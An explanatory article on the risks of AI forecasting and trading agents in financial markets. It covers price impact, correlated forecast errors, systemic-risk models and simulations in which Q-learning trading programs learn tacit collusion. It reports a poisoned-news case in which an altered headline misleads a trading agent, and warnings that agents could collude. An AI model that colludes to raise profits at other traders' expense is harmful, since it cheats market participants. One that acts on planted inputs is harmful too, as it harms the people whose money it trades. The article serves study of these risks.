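# Risks of automated prediction systems in financial markets: speculation, unfair advantage and misuse

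## How a forecast becomes a trade, and what could go wrong

In finance, an automated prediction system is software that forecasts prices, returns or market events. Some firms show its forecasts to a person, who decides whether to trade. Others connect it to a trading agent, a program that chooses and places trades within limits set by its operator. Hedge funds were already hiring mathematicians to build statistical models in the 1990s, and since 2026 private savers have been able to run trading agents from an ordinary brokerage account. Regulators and researchers have four main fears about what happens between the arrival of the data and the finished trade: that these systems amplify market swings, feed speculation, give some participants an unfair advantage, and are open to misuse.

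### The market that a forecast enters

A share's fundamental value is what the share is worth given the income it will yield. Nobody knows that value exactly outside simulations, so traders work from estimates, and they trade when their estimates or their needs differ. An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, sometimes only at a stated price. Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so firms called market makers quote prices at which they will deal with either, such as buying at $49.99 and selling at $50.01. The two-cent gap, called the spread, compensates the market maker for holding shares that may lose value and for sometimes dealing with people who know more.

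Many people trade without knowing more than others in the market. A retired couple might sell shares to fix a roof, or an index fund might buy because savers have sent it money. Economists call traders like these noise traders, because their orders carry no information about fundamental value. Market makers lose money to better-informed traders and recover it from noise traders.

A market has liquidity when someone can trade a large amount without moving the price much. Traders who expect a price to fall can sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back at a lower price before returning them. Leverage means trading with borrowed money, which multiplies both gains and losses.

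*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) describes a market as a system for processing information that turns facts about the world into prices. Hall, a former trader who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, distinguishes two styles of trading. A value trader looks for facts about the economy or a company that the price does not yet reflect. A flow-analysis trader studies who is about to buy or sell, and may sell a share that is already cheap because more sellers are on the way. Automated systems can do either, and the difference matters a good deal for concerns about speculation.

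### One forecast, step by step

In this hypothetical example, a firm has $100 million of capital, and a stock is priced at $50 a share. Investors trade $500 million of the stock on a normal day, and its price typically moves 2% a day (its daily volatility).

Overnight, a supplier to the company reports strong sales. The firm's software turns the news into numbers, adds them to the share's price history, and passes everything to a model. The model outputs an expected return of +0.4% over the next day. This is an average over many similar days and a weak guide to this one. If returns follow a bell curve, the share will still fall on about 42 of every 100 such days.

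Next the firm needs a position size. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, names two classical rules. Mean-variance optimisation weighs expected return against risk across a whole portfolio. The Kelly criterion picks the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, which for a single share is roughly the expected return divided by the square of the volatility. Here that gives 0.004 ÷ 0.02² = 10, so the stake would be ten times the firm's capital, or $1 billion, in a share that trades $500 million a day. The formula makes no allowance for error in the forecast. Suppose the firm is less sure and takes one-fiftieth of the Kelly stake, or $20 million.

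The firm then applies its risk limits, which cap any single position at 5% of capital, so the order shrinks to $5 million, or 100,000 shares.

An execution program now splits the order into small pieces and sends them to the exchange over several hours. Each piece still pushes the price up a little, and for large orders this price impact soon dominates the total cost, as *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial markets* (2011) explains. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, measured the effect using every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. Impact grew with the square root of order size:

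impact ≈ c × daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily volume)

The constant c averaged 0.842 across shares. For the $5 million order, the impact is 0.842 × 2% × √0.01, or about 0.17%.

The firm pays less than the full 0.17% on average because it buys its first shares before most of the rise. If the price climbs along the same square-root curve as the order fills, the average extra cost is two-thirds of the full rise, or about 0.11%. Selling a day later costs another 0.11% if the rise caused by the firm's buying has faded by then, and the spread adds 0.04%. The round trip therefore costs 0.26%, which reduces the forecast gain to 0.14%.

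| Order | Share of daily volume | Price impact | Round-trip cost | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1% | 0.17% | 0.26% | gain of $6,800 |
| $10 million | 2% | 0.24% | 0.36% | gain of $4,200 |
| $20 million | 4% | 0.34% | 0.49% | loss of $17,800 |

The $20 million position given by the sizing rule would lose money on average even though the forecast is correct. The best size on these assumptions is about $5.7 million. If four firms run the same model and each buys $5 million, all four should also expect a loss, provided their combined orders move the price as much as a single $20 million order would. The $6,800 gain is also tiny compared with the $100,000 by which a $5 million holding moves on a typical day, so the firm depends on repeating the trade across many shares and many days.

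The square-root shape of the cost estimate seems reliable for orders of this size, although *Order flow and price formation* (2021) reports that very small orders fit a straight line better, and *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) notes that theorists disagree on why the law holds. The constant is less certain. Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, estimated 0.69 for Apple shares, or 0.34 after correcting for bias, and the lower figure would double the firm's expected profit. When Sato and Kanazawa grouped their data by trader instead of by share, the average was 1.501, which would turn the profit into a small loss. Yet of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely, only 47 included explicit transaction costs.

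### Three generations of system

The model in the example belongs to the oldest generation of these systems, which make statistical and machine-learning forecasts. A decision tree, for instance, sorts past days by yes-or-no questions (did a supplier report strong sales? did the share fall yesterday?) and outputs the average return on the days with the same answers. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), firms that trade by algorithm in highly liquid markets already use such techniques to improve the forecasts behind their strategies. The output is a number, which people or separate rules then turn into trades.

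Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, combines these steps. The program observes the market, tries an order, receives a reward such as profit after costs, and learns to repeat the actions that earned the highest rewards. It may never produce a forecast that anyone can read. Its designers choose the reward, and training determines the behaviour. This is why Hall worried about the gap between a trader's reward, which is profit, and the public interest in a stable market.

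The newest generation consists of language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, which can read the supplier's announcement itself and answer with a forecast or an order. Xia and colleagues report that even light models take hundreds of milliseconds per answer, which is too slow for high-frequency trading, where firms compete in microseconds. Language models are better suited to decisions that can wait seconds or days. Developers also combine the generations. They can feed a language model's reading of the news into an older forecasting model, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes developers using reinforcement learning to tune language models directly on trading rewards.

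Firms can use newer forecasting methods without letting them decide what to trade. Hall understood in 2024 that firms were using deep learning to find trading signals, then running those signals through simpler, more predictable programs. In April 2025, the Bank of England saw no widespread use of autonomous AI trading models. Seers (2026) reported that the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, said trading firms mostly limited autonomous AI to lower-risk operational tasks.

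Retail brokers seem to have moved faster. The crypto exchange Coinbase opened customer accounts to AI assistants in June 2026, and the German broker Scalable Capital has since followed (The News International, *Your AI agent can now trade your money*, 2026). In September, the US brokerage Robinhood offered agents built on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Customers of an earlier, more technical version had already opened over 150,000 accounts for agents (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026).

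### Where a person can still decide

A person can step in at nearly every stage of the worked example. Staff choose the data and approve the model before it runs. A portfolio manager can ignore the +0.4% forecast or cut the position. A risk officer sets the 5% limit, and a trader can approve the order before it is sent. Once the order is live, someone can still use a kill switch, a control that stops the program and cancels its open orders.

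Which of these are practical depends on speed. A person has time to approve an order that will take hours to fill, but nobody can approve each order in a market that moves in microseconds. There, people can only choose the model, set the limits and use the kill switch. Breeden expects the same problem with agents more generally, and FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* quotes Breeden as saying that relying on a human in the loop for every action "is unlikely to be realistic". Robinhood makes approval optional. Its customers give the agent a separate account, and they can cap how much it trades at a time and ask to confirm each trade, but they can also set it a strategy to run while they sleep.

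### The benefits claimed

The first benefit is faster price discovery, the process by which prices come to reflect what people know. In the example, the firm's buying makes the share price reflect the supplier's good news sooner. The Bank of England expects AI to bring new sources of information into prices faster and more accurately.

Lower trading costs are another benefit. The International Monetary Fund argued in *Artificial Intelligence Can Make Markets More Efficient—and More Volatile* (2024) that the latest AI can improve risk management and deepen liquidity. Under the square-root formula, doubling the daily volume at the same volatility would cut the impact of the $5 million order from 0.17% to 0.12%, and pension funds would share in that saving.

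Brokers make a third claim, that these systems widen access to analysis. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, promises customers "tools once reserved for hedge funds, big banks, and quant firms". The tools may well be comparable, but they are less likely to bring comparable profits, because a forecast loses value as more people trade on it, and customers who choose from the same few models may well receive similar forecasts.

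### Four fears

Amplified swings are price moves larger than the news justifies. They are easiest to explain with leverage. Suppose a fund has $20 million of its own money and borrows $80 million to hold $100 million of the share. A 2% fall costs it $2 million, a tenth of its capital. To get back to five times leverage, it must sell $8 million of shares. If ten such funds have bought on the same forecast, they sell $80 million between them, and the formula above implies a further fall of about 0.7%. That fall enters every model's data and may trigger another round of selling.

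Something similar can happen without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes leveraged hedge funds following similar strategies in many government bond markets, and links their selling to a recent rise in French borrowing costs. The worry is that automated prediction makes similar positions more common. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee looked at what happens when many AI agents respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Hall expected a shift to neural networks to make traders behave more alike, but called this an intuition and acknowledged that a market of machines might be just as diverse as a market of people.

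Speculation is trading to profit from a change in price, and most of it is useful. When the retired couple sells, a speculator who thinks the share is underpriced can buy it, which supplies liquidity and moves the price towards fundamental value. Regulators worry about excessive speculation, in which people borrow to buy a share because its price is rising and others will probably follow, whatever the share is worth. For example, a saver might tell an agent to borrow and buy more each time a popular share gains 3%, then leave it to trade overnight, unattended. Since nobody can observe fundamental value, it is hard in practice to tell useful speculation from excessive speculation, so supervisors watch for signs of excess instead. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, lists stretched valuations and rising leverage among retail investors as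 two of their concerns.

The fear of unfair advantage is that some participants profit from speed, data or computing power that others cannot get. Hall recalled preparing several possible trades before the US employment figures came out, then rushing to place the right one. Hall said no sensible person now believes that a human can reliably make money that way. A saver who reads the same figures a second later deals at a price that programs have already moved. Few people object to profits from better analysis. The objection is stronger when profits come from weaker competition, for example if market makers' programs all learn to keep the spread at four cents when competition would have brought it down to two. Jakubowski (2026) reported in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall later warned, in November 2026, that AI trading agents could collude.

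Misuse covers both people who use a prediction system to cheat and people who feed it false information. Hall raised the possibility that someone could flip a model's signal from "buy" to "strong sell" with a tiny, deliberate change in market prices, and that the humans in charge could not tell whether the model had made an error or found something real. Ren and colleagues describe an invented case in which an altered headline announcing an upgrade of the chipmaker Nvidia reaches an agent's news feed, and the agent records that the company's outlook is good. It buys 2,000 shares on the third day and, with a person's approval, 1,000 more on the fifth. Nobody investigates until a loss appears on the ninth day.

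## Economic theory: when shared forecasts steady prices and when they destabilise them

In the simplest economic models, better forecasts steady prices because they make useful speculation more accurate. If a pension fund that needs cash sells shares and pushes their price from $50 to $48, traders with good forecasts buy until the price is close to $50 again.

Milton Friedman made a general defence of speculation in 1953. He argued that speculators who buy high and sell low make price swings worse but also lose money, so the ones who survive should be those who steady prices. But in 1990 Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann pointed out that a well-informed trader can profit from buying a share above its value if trend-followers will pay even more for it tomorrow. A prediction system therefore tends to calm a market when it forecasts fundamental value, but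 may not when it forecasts what other traders will do next.

### When traders make the same mistakes

Forecasts of fundamental value can also distort prices if they all err in the same direction. Suppose N traders each estimate a share's value, and the price settles at the average of their estimates. Each estimate has an error with standard deviation σ, roughly its typical size. The correlation between any two traders' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical.

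The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are N variances of σ² each, and N(N−1) covariances of ρσ² each. Taking the average means dividing the sum by N, which divides its variance by N²:

variance of the average error = [Nσ² + N(N−1)ρσ²] ÷ N² = (1−ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more traders join. The second does not contain N at all, so no number of extra traders will reduce it. With σ = 1%, the typical error in the price is:

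| Traders | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32% | 0.57% |
| 100 | 0.10% | 0.51% |
| 1,000 | 0.03% | 0.50% |

For a $50 share and 100 traders, correlation raises the typical error from 5 cents to 25 cents, which makes the 100 traders about as accurate as four independent ones.

Every trader can therefore become more accurate while the market price becomes less accurate. Suppose 100 human analysts have independent errors of 2% each, so that the price is typically wrong by 0.2%. If they all switch to AI forecasts whose errors are only 1% each but have a correlation of 0.25, the price is typically wrong by 0.51%.

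That comparison understates how correlated human forecasters' errors are, since they read the same newspapers and went to the same business schools. If the correlation were just 0.1, the price would have been wrong by 0.66% before the switch to AI, and the switch would improve it. Experiments with language models (covered later) can measure whether AI forecasts are correlated, but showing that they are isn't enough to make the case against them. They must be *more* correlated than the forecasts they replace, by enough to outweigh any gain in accuracy.

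### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The formula treats the share's value as fixed while traders estimate it. In practice, forecasts can change what they forecast, which computer scientists call performative prediction. Juan Perdomo and colleagues formally defined the idea in 2020, but finance has older examples. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in 2006 that the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options changed the options market because traders used it to set prices.

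A model's forecast that a share will rise can come true simply because people buy in response. When developers retrain the model, the new data include the rise it helped to cause, so the forecast looks better than it was. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, call this a "competence illusion". They combine it with correlated errors in a model of systemic risk, the risk that trouble spreads across the whole financial system.

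Their starting point is a standard model that Albert Kyle published in 1985. A market maker sees only the total flow of orders, can't tell informed traders from noise traders, and moves the price in proportion to the flow. Meng and Chen add institutions whose AI forecasts share a common error, and let the resulting prices feed back into fundamental value. They sum up the danger in one quantity, the coupling:

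r = φρβ ÷ λ′(φ)

- φ is adoption, the share of institutions that trade on AI forecasts.
- ρ is the weight of the common error in each AI forecast, from 0 to 1. This is not quite the ρ of the earlier formula. If the common and private errors are equally large, the correlation between two forecasts is ρ², so a weight of 0.6 means a correlation of 0.36.
- β is the fraction of any gap between price and value that passes into the value itself in the next period.
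- λ′(φ) is price impact after allowing for this feedback. It depends on adoption.

β is the least familiar of these. Suppose a share worth $50 falls to $45 because many models make the same mistake. Lenders see the lower price and charge the company more, and its shares become worth less as collateral. With β = 0.28, the company loses 28% of the $5 gap, and its shares are now really worth $48.60. Models retrained on the new data then forecast a lower value, with some justification, and their users sell again.

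Each round of selling is r times the size of the one before, so the total effect is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1−r) times that of the first round. Meng and Chen call 1/(1−r) the multiplier. It measures how much larger the gap between price and value is in the worst cases, compared with a market without AI traders. The multiplier is 1.33 at r = 0.25 and grows without limit as r approaches 1.

### Where the steep rise in risk comes from

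Meng and Chen argue mainly that risk grows faster than adoption. They estimate φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes worst-case losses 18% to 54% larger. They don't give a value for λ′, but their range for r implies that it lies between about 0.34 and 0.78.

If λ′ is set at a round 0.5, then at 35% adoption r = 0.35 × 0.60 × 0.28 ÷ 0.5 = 0.12 and the multiplier is 1.13. At 70% adoption, r = 0.24 and the multiplier is 1.31. Doubling adoption therefore somewhat more than doubles the extra loss, from 13% to 31%. This disproportionate rise follows from the shape of 1/(1−r), and Meng and Chen acknowledge that any model with a feedback loop would produce it.

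Two further assumptions make the rise steeper. One is that price impact falls as adoption grows. When many AI traders act on a common error, the market maker can partly predict their orders and moves the price less in response. In the equations,

λ(φ) = λ₀ ÷ √(1 + φ²ρ²s²)

where λ₀ is price impact with no AI traders and s is the standard deviation of the common error divided by that of fundamental value. (λ′ adds φρβ/N to this, which is negligible when there are many institutions.) The other assumption is that ρ and β themselves rise with adoption, because more firms buy from the same vendors and AI trades make up more of the market. The table compares the assumptions, with λ₀ = 0.5 throughout.

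| Assumption | Extra worst-case loss at 35% adoption | At 70% adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Price impact, ρ and β all fixed | 13% | 31% |
| Price impact falls, s = 1 | 14% | 34% |
| Price impact falls, s = 3 | 16% | 61% |
| Price impact fixed, ρ and β double with adoption | 3% | 31% |

Falling price impact makes little difference unless the common error is much larger than the normal variation in value. It is also the hardest step to accept. In Kyle's model, a lower λ means a deeper market, where each order moves the price less. Meng and Chen describe the same fall as a loss of depth and treat it as a source of danger, but they don't give a convincing reason why smaller price moves per order should make a market more fragile. The middle two rows therefore deserve less trust than the others.

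The last row seems more important. If ρ and β rise with adoption, a market can look safe for years and then quickly become risky, and early measurements would be falsely reassuring.

These effects depend on feedback. If β is zero, r is zero and the multiplier is 1, however many firms use AI and however similar their forecasts are. Correlated errors still make prices noisier, as in the formula for N traders, but the noise doesn't build on itself.

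The rest of the model concerns how a market gets into this state and whether it can get out. Fund managers who depart from their peers and then underperform risk losing their jobs. Meng and Chen show that if this pressure is strong enough, adoption can jump suddenly from a low level to a high one. Analysts who stop making their own forecasts also get worse at it, which makes going back harder. In a simulation with 500 institutions, the move to AI took about eight simulated years and the return took more than fifteen. But adoption that started at 10% levelled off at about 40%, well short of the near-universal use that the theory allows. The simulation also uses the same basic assumptions as the equations, so it can show that those assumptions are consistent with each other, but not that they are true.

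### From one faulty model to a faulty market

Nagaraj and Lee (2026) raise a similar concern in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, but they start from how banks already manage the risk of a single model. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. A bank calculates its expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability of default, the fraction lost in a default, and the amount lent. For an AI agent, Nagaraj and Lee replace these with the probability of a harmful action, its severity, and how far the agent's permissions let the harm spread.

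This works for one agent, but supervisors go wrong when they add up the risks of many agents as if each failed independently. Suppose each of several thousand firms loses $150,000 in an ordinary period through its own small errors, and in 3% of periods a fault in its AI model costs it another $1 million. Each firm's expected loss is $180,000 per period.

If the faults are independent, about 3% of firms suffer one in each period, and the average loss across firms is close to $180,000. If all the firms use the same model, the fault strikes all of them at once or none of them. The expected loss is the same, but the fault occurs in three-fifths of the worst 5% of periods, so the average loss in those periods is $150,000 + 0.6 × $1 million = $750,000 per firm. Adding more firms doesn't reduce this loss. This is the same result as the ρσ² term, applied to rare disasters instead of everyday errors.

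Nagaraj and Lee then let the agents react to one another. Each agent's losses now include a fraction of the average loss among its peers, for example because it copies their trades. If that fraction is 0.6, everything is multiplied by 1/(1−0.6), or 2.5, and the $750,000 becomes $1,875,000. (They write the fraction as λ, which has nothing to do with price impact.)

Their most interesting result concerns firms that have taken the obvious precaution of using different models, with no shared fault. The agents have in common only the conditions that make them copy each other. Suppose the fraction they copy from their peers is 0.1 in calm periods and 0.6 under stress, which occurs in 3% of periods. The average loss per firm is then $167,000 in calm periods and $375,000 under stress. In the worst 5% of periods it averages $292,000, against $173,000 overall, and adding more firms again doesn't reduce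 this loss.

Requiring firms to use different models, the usual remedy for correlated errors, would therefore do nothing here. Splitting the agents into separate groups that can't react to each other would help, but the excess shrinks slowly as the number of groups grows. With 16 groups, about a fifth of it remains. Even that reduction requires each group's periods of stress to be independent of the others', which is unlikely in a market-wide panic.

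Nagaraj and Lee chose all of these parameters for illustration (the dollar amounts here express their units as money). They say that the rise in copying under stress is a conjecture that no experiment has tested. They also model harm in general, without prices. In a market, other firms might step in to buy cheaply when one firm sells in a panic, but their equations don't include such buyers.

### Why each firm gains by acting first

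There is good reason to expect firms to watch each other more closely under stress. Danielsson's keynote slides, *AI and Financial Stability* (2025), describe the start of a crisis as each bank's choice, after a shock, between running (selling quickly) and staying. Staying is the right choice if no crisis follows, but if one does, it is best to have run before the majority did.

Whether a bank should sell an asset can depend on what other holders do. For example, a bank might hold bonds worth $100 million. If it sells now, it gets $98 million. If it waits and the other holders also wait, the bonds keep their full value. If it waits and the others sell first, it gets only $90 million. The expected value of waiting is $100 million minus $10 million times the probability that the others will sell, so the bank should sell if it puts that probability above 20%.

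Suppose every bank has a system that makes this calculation. At an estimated probability of 15%, all of them keep their bonds, and some may even buy from nervous sellers. If a rumour raises the estimate to 25%, all of them sell, and the estimate turns out to be far too low because they acted on it. This is another case of performative prediction, but it requires only that the banks predict one another well, not that they share a mistake about what the bonds are worth.

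AI programs could decide to sell in minutes, whereas human committees might take days to gather the facts and agree. During that time, a central bank can offer loans or better information can arrive. A bank that knows its rivals have such programs can't safely wait for its own committee, so it has a reason to automate the decision too, even if every bank would prefer a slower market.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, argue that AI may either stabilise the financial system and prevent crises or increase systemic risk, depending on how severe the shock is, what objectives the AI has, and how much each firm's best action depends on what the others do. When a shock is mild, firms profit by buying what others are selling, which absorbs the shock. They expect the crises that do happen to be more intense than past ones.

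If they are right, regulators could infer very little from a long calm spell. In Meng and Chen's model, heavy AI adoption similarly lowers everyday volatility but raises it in the worst cases. A risk measure based on recent price swings would then fall as the danger rose.

### When an edge is unfair

The dangers discussed so far come from forecasts that everyone shares, while the fear of unfair advantage is about forecasts that only some people have. Reducing one problem can worsen the other. If regulators could give every trader the same excellent forecast, the advantage would disappear, but the traders' errors would be almost perfectly correlated.

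A market in which nobody has an edge is an unworkable goal, as Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could profit from research, and since research costs money, nobody would do it. But if nobody did any research, prices would reflect very little, and the first person to do some could make large profits. So neither extreme can last. The market settles where prices are informative but imperfect, and the profit from better information just covers the cost of getting it.

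For example, suppose informed traders can earn a total of $10 million a year from mistakes in a share's price, mostly at the expense of noise traders, and that proper research costs each firm $1 million a year. If five firms do the research, each earns $2 million before costs, so others will want to join. With ten firms, each earns just enough to cover its costs. If AI then cuts the cost of research to $250,000, up to 40 firms could cover their costs. The real number would be lower, because each new firm's trades make the price more accurate and leave less profit to share.

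On this view, trading profits pay for the research that makes prices accurate, so they are not in themselves a sign of unfairness. People who do no research also benefit, because they can buy and sell at roughly the right price. If a regulator banned all profit from better forecasts, prices would become less accurate.

But the argument justifies only enough profit to pay for information that prices would otherwise lack. If a firm spends $1 million a year on research and earns $5 million from it year after year, it is worth asking whether competitors are kept out by rare skill or by an exclusive contract for data that they would gladly buy. The argument does not justify profits from weak competition, such as those of trading programs that learn to collude.

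It is also a poor defence of speed. A firm that works out from suppliers' reports that a company is doing well has added information to the price, but reading a public announcement a millisecond before rivals adds almost nothing, because the price would have moved a moment later anyway. In 1971 Jack Hirshleifer distinguished the value of information to the person who has it from its value to society, and a race for speed can be profitable for the winner but almost entirely wasteful for society.

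Grossman and Stiglitz's argument implies two opposing effects on correlated errors. If everyone relies on one vendor's forecast and it is wrong, an independent researcher can make money by betting against it, which ought to limit how similar forecasts become. But if a cheap forecast is nearly as good as a firm's own, the firm is tempted to stop paying for research, and each firm that does so removes an independent opinion from the market. The career pressure in Meng and Chen's model also discourages independent views, because a fund manager who bets against the crowd may be fired before the bet proves right.

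### The numbers theory cannot supply

How much this matters depends on the real values of ρ, β and φ, and nobody has good estimates of them. Meng and Chen have made a serious attempt to estimate them from the quarterly holdings reports that large investment managers file with US regulators.

The estimate of ρ comes from comparing investment returns within pairs of institutions. Returns differed 36% less between two AI-using institutions than between two others. In the model, the difference between two AI forecasts shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ², so 1 − ρ² = 0.64 and ρ = 0.60. This assumes that AI and human forecasters make private errors of about the same size. It also assumes that similar returns come from similar forecasts, but they may arise because institutions hold shares in the same large technology companies.

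They did try to rule out the possibility that AI-using firms suffer together in a crisis because they have borrowed too much. If so, these firms' returns should spread apart under stress, as some are forced to sell sooner than others. The spread among AI users grew by only 8%, which could easily be chance, against 41% among other firms. This fits their theory, but the data cover few crisis quarters, so a real increase among AI users could have gone unnoticed.

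The value of β is less certain. Meng and Chen inferred it from how long gaps between prices and estimates of fundamental value tend to last, but they point out that a gap can also last without any feedback, because investors are sensibly taking time to learn. β probably also varies a great deal between companies. A fall in its share price can ruin a bank if it frightens depositors into withdrawing their money, while a profitable company with no debt may be barely affected.

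Estimates of adoption depend on what counts as using AI, although adoption sounds like the easiest of the three to measure. Meng and Chen inferred their 70% adoption figure from the growing similarity of institutions' portfolios, which comes close to assuming what they want to show. A firm whose analysts use a language model to summarise reports has adopted AI in some sense, but may still trade on its own judgement. The relevant measure for correlated errors is how much money follows the forecasts.

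These uncertainties multiply. If λ′ stays at 0.5 and φ = 0.2, ρ = 0.3 and β = 0.1, AI adds only about 1% to worst-case losses, too little to concern a regulator. With φ = 0.9, ρ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, worst-case losses are more than three and a half times as large as they would be without AI. Meng and Chen suggest that an outage at a major AI vendor could help to estimate β, since the forecasts would stop while the rest of the market carried on.

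## Simulated markets: trading programs that learn to collude and manipulate

Trading programs may be able to learn tacit collusion by themselves. In tacit collusion, competitors sustain higher profits than competition would allow, without any agreement or communication. This is hard to find in real markets because outsiders can't see which firm uses which program or what a share is really worth. It is easier to find in a simulation, where researchers know both.

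### How Q-learning works

The main simulations use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with a row for each situation it can meet and a column for each action it can take. Each entry, called a Q-value, estimates the total future profit from taking that action in that situation and choosing well afterwards. Each round of learning has four steps:

1. The program observes the situation, such as the last price and the latest news.
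2. It usually picks the action with the highest Q-value in that row (exploitation), but sometimes picks one at random (exploration). Random picks become rarer as training goes on.
3. It makes a profit or loss, and the situation changes.
4. It updates the one entry that it used:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

Here α, the forgetting rate, is the weight on the latest round, and ρ is how much a profit in the next round counts compared with the same profit now.

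With α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.95, an action that earns a profit of 54 in every round has a Q-value of 54 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = 1,080. If this round brings 74 instead, and the best entry in the next row is also 1,080, the latest round gives an estimate of 74 + 0.95 × 1,080 = 1,100. The entry then becomes 0.99 × 1,080 + 0.01 × 1,100 = 1,080.2. One good round barely changes the entry, which is partly why training takes millions of rounds.

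Nothing in the table represents other traders. They affect the program only through the prices it observes and the profits it makes.

### A market with two programs

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put such programs into an extended version of Kyle's model. In each round, traders deal in a new short-lived asset, such as an option about to expire, and learn its value at the end. The market has four kinds of participant:

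- Two informed programs know the asset's value before they trade. They play the part of hedge funds that already have a good forecast and must decide how much to buy or sell.
- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts.
- Inattentive investors ignore the news. They buy when the price is below its long-run average and sell when it is above, like small investors who trade on price charts.
- A market maker sees the combined orders of the programs and noise traders, and sets a price that limits both its own holdings and its pricing errors.

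Each program observes the last price, the last value and the current value. With 31 possible prices, 10 possible values and 15 order sizes, its table has 46,500 entries.

Dou and colleagues compare the programs with two benchmarks. In competition, each trader maximises its own profit in the current round, given what the other does. In a cartel, the two act as a single monopolist. The orders are:

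competitive order = (v − v̄) ÷ [(N + 1)λ]

cartel order = (v − v̄) ÷ (2Nλ)

where v is the asset's value, v̄ is its long-run average, λ is the price impact of each unit traded and N is the number of informed traders. All N orders together move the price by Nλ times the size of one. With two traders, competition therefore moves the price two-thirds of the way from v̄ to v, and a cartel moves it halfway. Even competitors hold back somewhat, because buying more would raise the price they pay.

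The profit measure, Δ, places the programs between these benchmarks:

Δ = (programs' profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The measure of collusion is 0 in perfect competition and 1 in a perfect cartel. In a market with very little noise, the trading programs averaged about 0.75 across 1,000 simulations, even though nobody had programmed them to cooperate and they had no way to communicate.

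The table applies the paper's formulas to this case. It shows prices for a $50 share after news that raises its value to $53, if both programs always hold back to the same degree.

| | Competition | Programs | Cartel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Profit per trader per round | 49 | 54 | 55 |
| Price after the news | $52.00 | $51.75 | $51.50 |

The programs' Δ of 0.75 corresponds to profits about 10% higher than those of traders who compete. The gain is modest because, with two traders, even a perfect cartel earns only 12.5% more.

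Prices also became less useful to everyone else. Price informativeness fell, because the programs' orders carried less of the news into the price. Liquidity fell too. (Dou and colleagues measure it by how little the market maker's holdings change when a noise trader places an order.)

The programs profit at other people's expense, but who loses depends on the noise level, which in the table is the standard deviation of noise traders' orders.

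| Noise level | Each program | Inattentive investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| 100 | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| 250 | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

Collusion causes only a small part of these losses. Even if the programs competed fully, inattentive investors would lose about 98 in the first market because they trade with people who know more.

### Low noise: punishment through the price

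Each program could earn more in any single round by trading more aggressively. In the low-noise market, the programs are held back by a price-trigger strategy, which Edward Green and Robert Porter described for human cartels in 1984. The programs all trade cautiously while the price stays near the level that cautious trading would produce. If the price moves too far from that level, they all trade aggressively for a while, and profits fall.

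By the paper's formulas, a member of a perfect cartel would gain about 7 by cheating for one round and lose about 6 in each round of full competition that followed, so it would take two rounds of punishment to deter cheating. At the milder restraint the programs reached, a cheater would gain less than 2 and lose nearly 5 in each round of punishment. Partial collusion is therefore easier to sustain, which may be why the programs stopped short of a full cartel.

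Dou and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. First, they forced one trained program to trade more aggressively for one round. It profited and its rival lost, but in the next round both traded aggressively and both earned less than usual. Second, they left the programs alone and moved the price with an unexpected noise order. An order about 0.25% as large as a program's own had no effect, while orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off aggressive trading of similar strength, as expected of a trigger. Third, they stopped the programs from observing the last price, and Δ fell to zero. The third test is the most convincing because it shows that the extra profit depends on the programs' ability to react to past prices.

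Each program stores what it learns in a table of numbers. Early in training, both programs mostly act at random, and aggressive trading earns the most against a random opponent. As random moves become rarer, both programs trade aggressively, prices move a long way and profits settle near the competitive level.

The programs still sometimes trade after the last price moved only modestly. Aggressive trading then leads back to large price movements and low profits, so its Q-value in that situation gradually falls. The Q-value of cautious trading hardly changes, because the programs rarely choose it, and eventually it is higher than that of aggressive trading. Once both programs switch to cautious trading, prices keep moving modestly and profits rise, which reinforces the switch. After a large price movement, aggressive trading still has the highest Q-value, so the programs trade aggressively.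 Neither program represents its rival or any rule that the rival has broken, although the response looks like punishment to an observer.

### High noise: learning to be timid

When noise orders are large, a program can no longer tell from the price what the other program did, and the punishments disappear. Dou and colleagues repeated the forced deviation in a market with a noise level of 100. The rival lost money but didn't change its behaviour. The programs still earned profits well above the competitive level.

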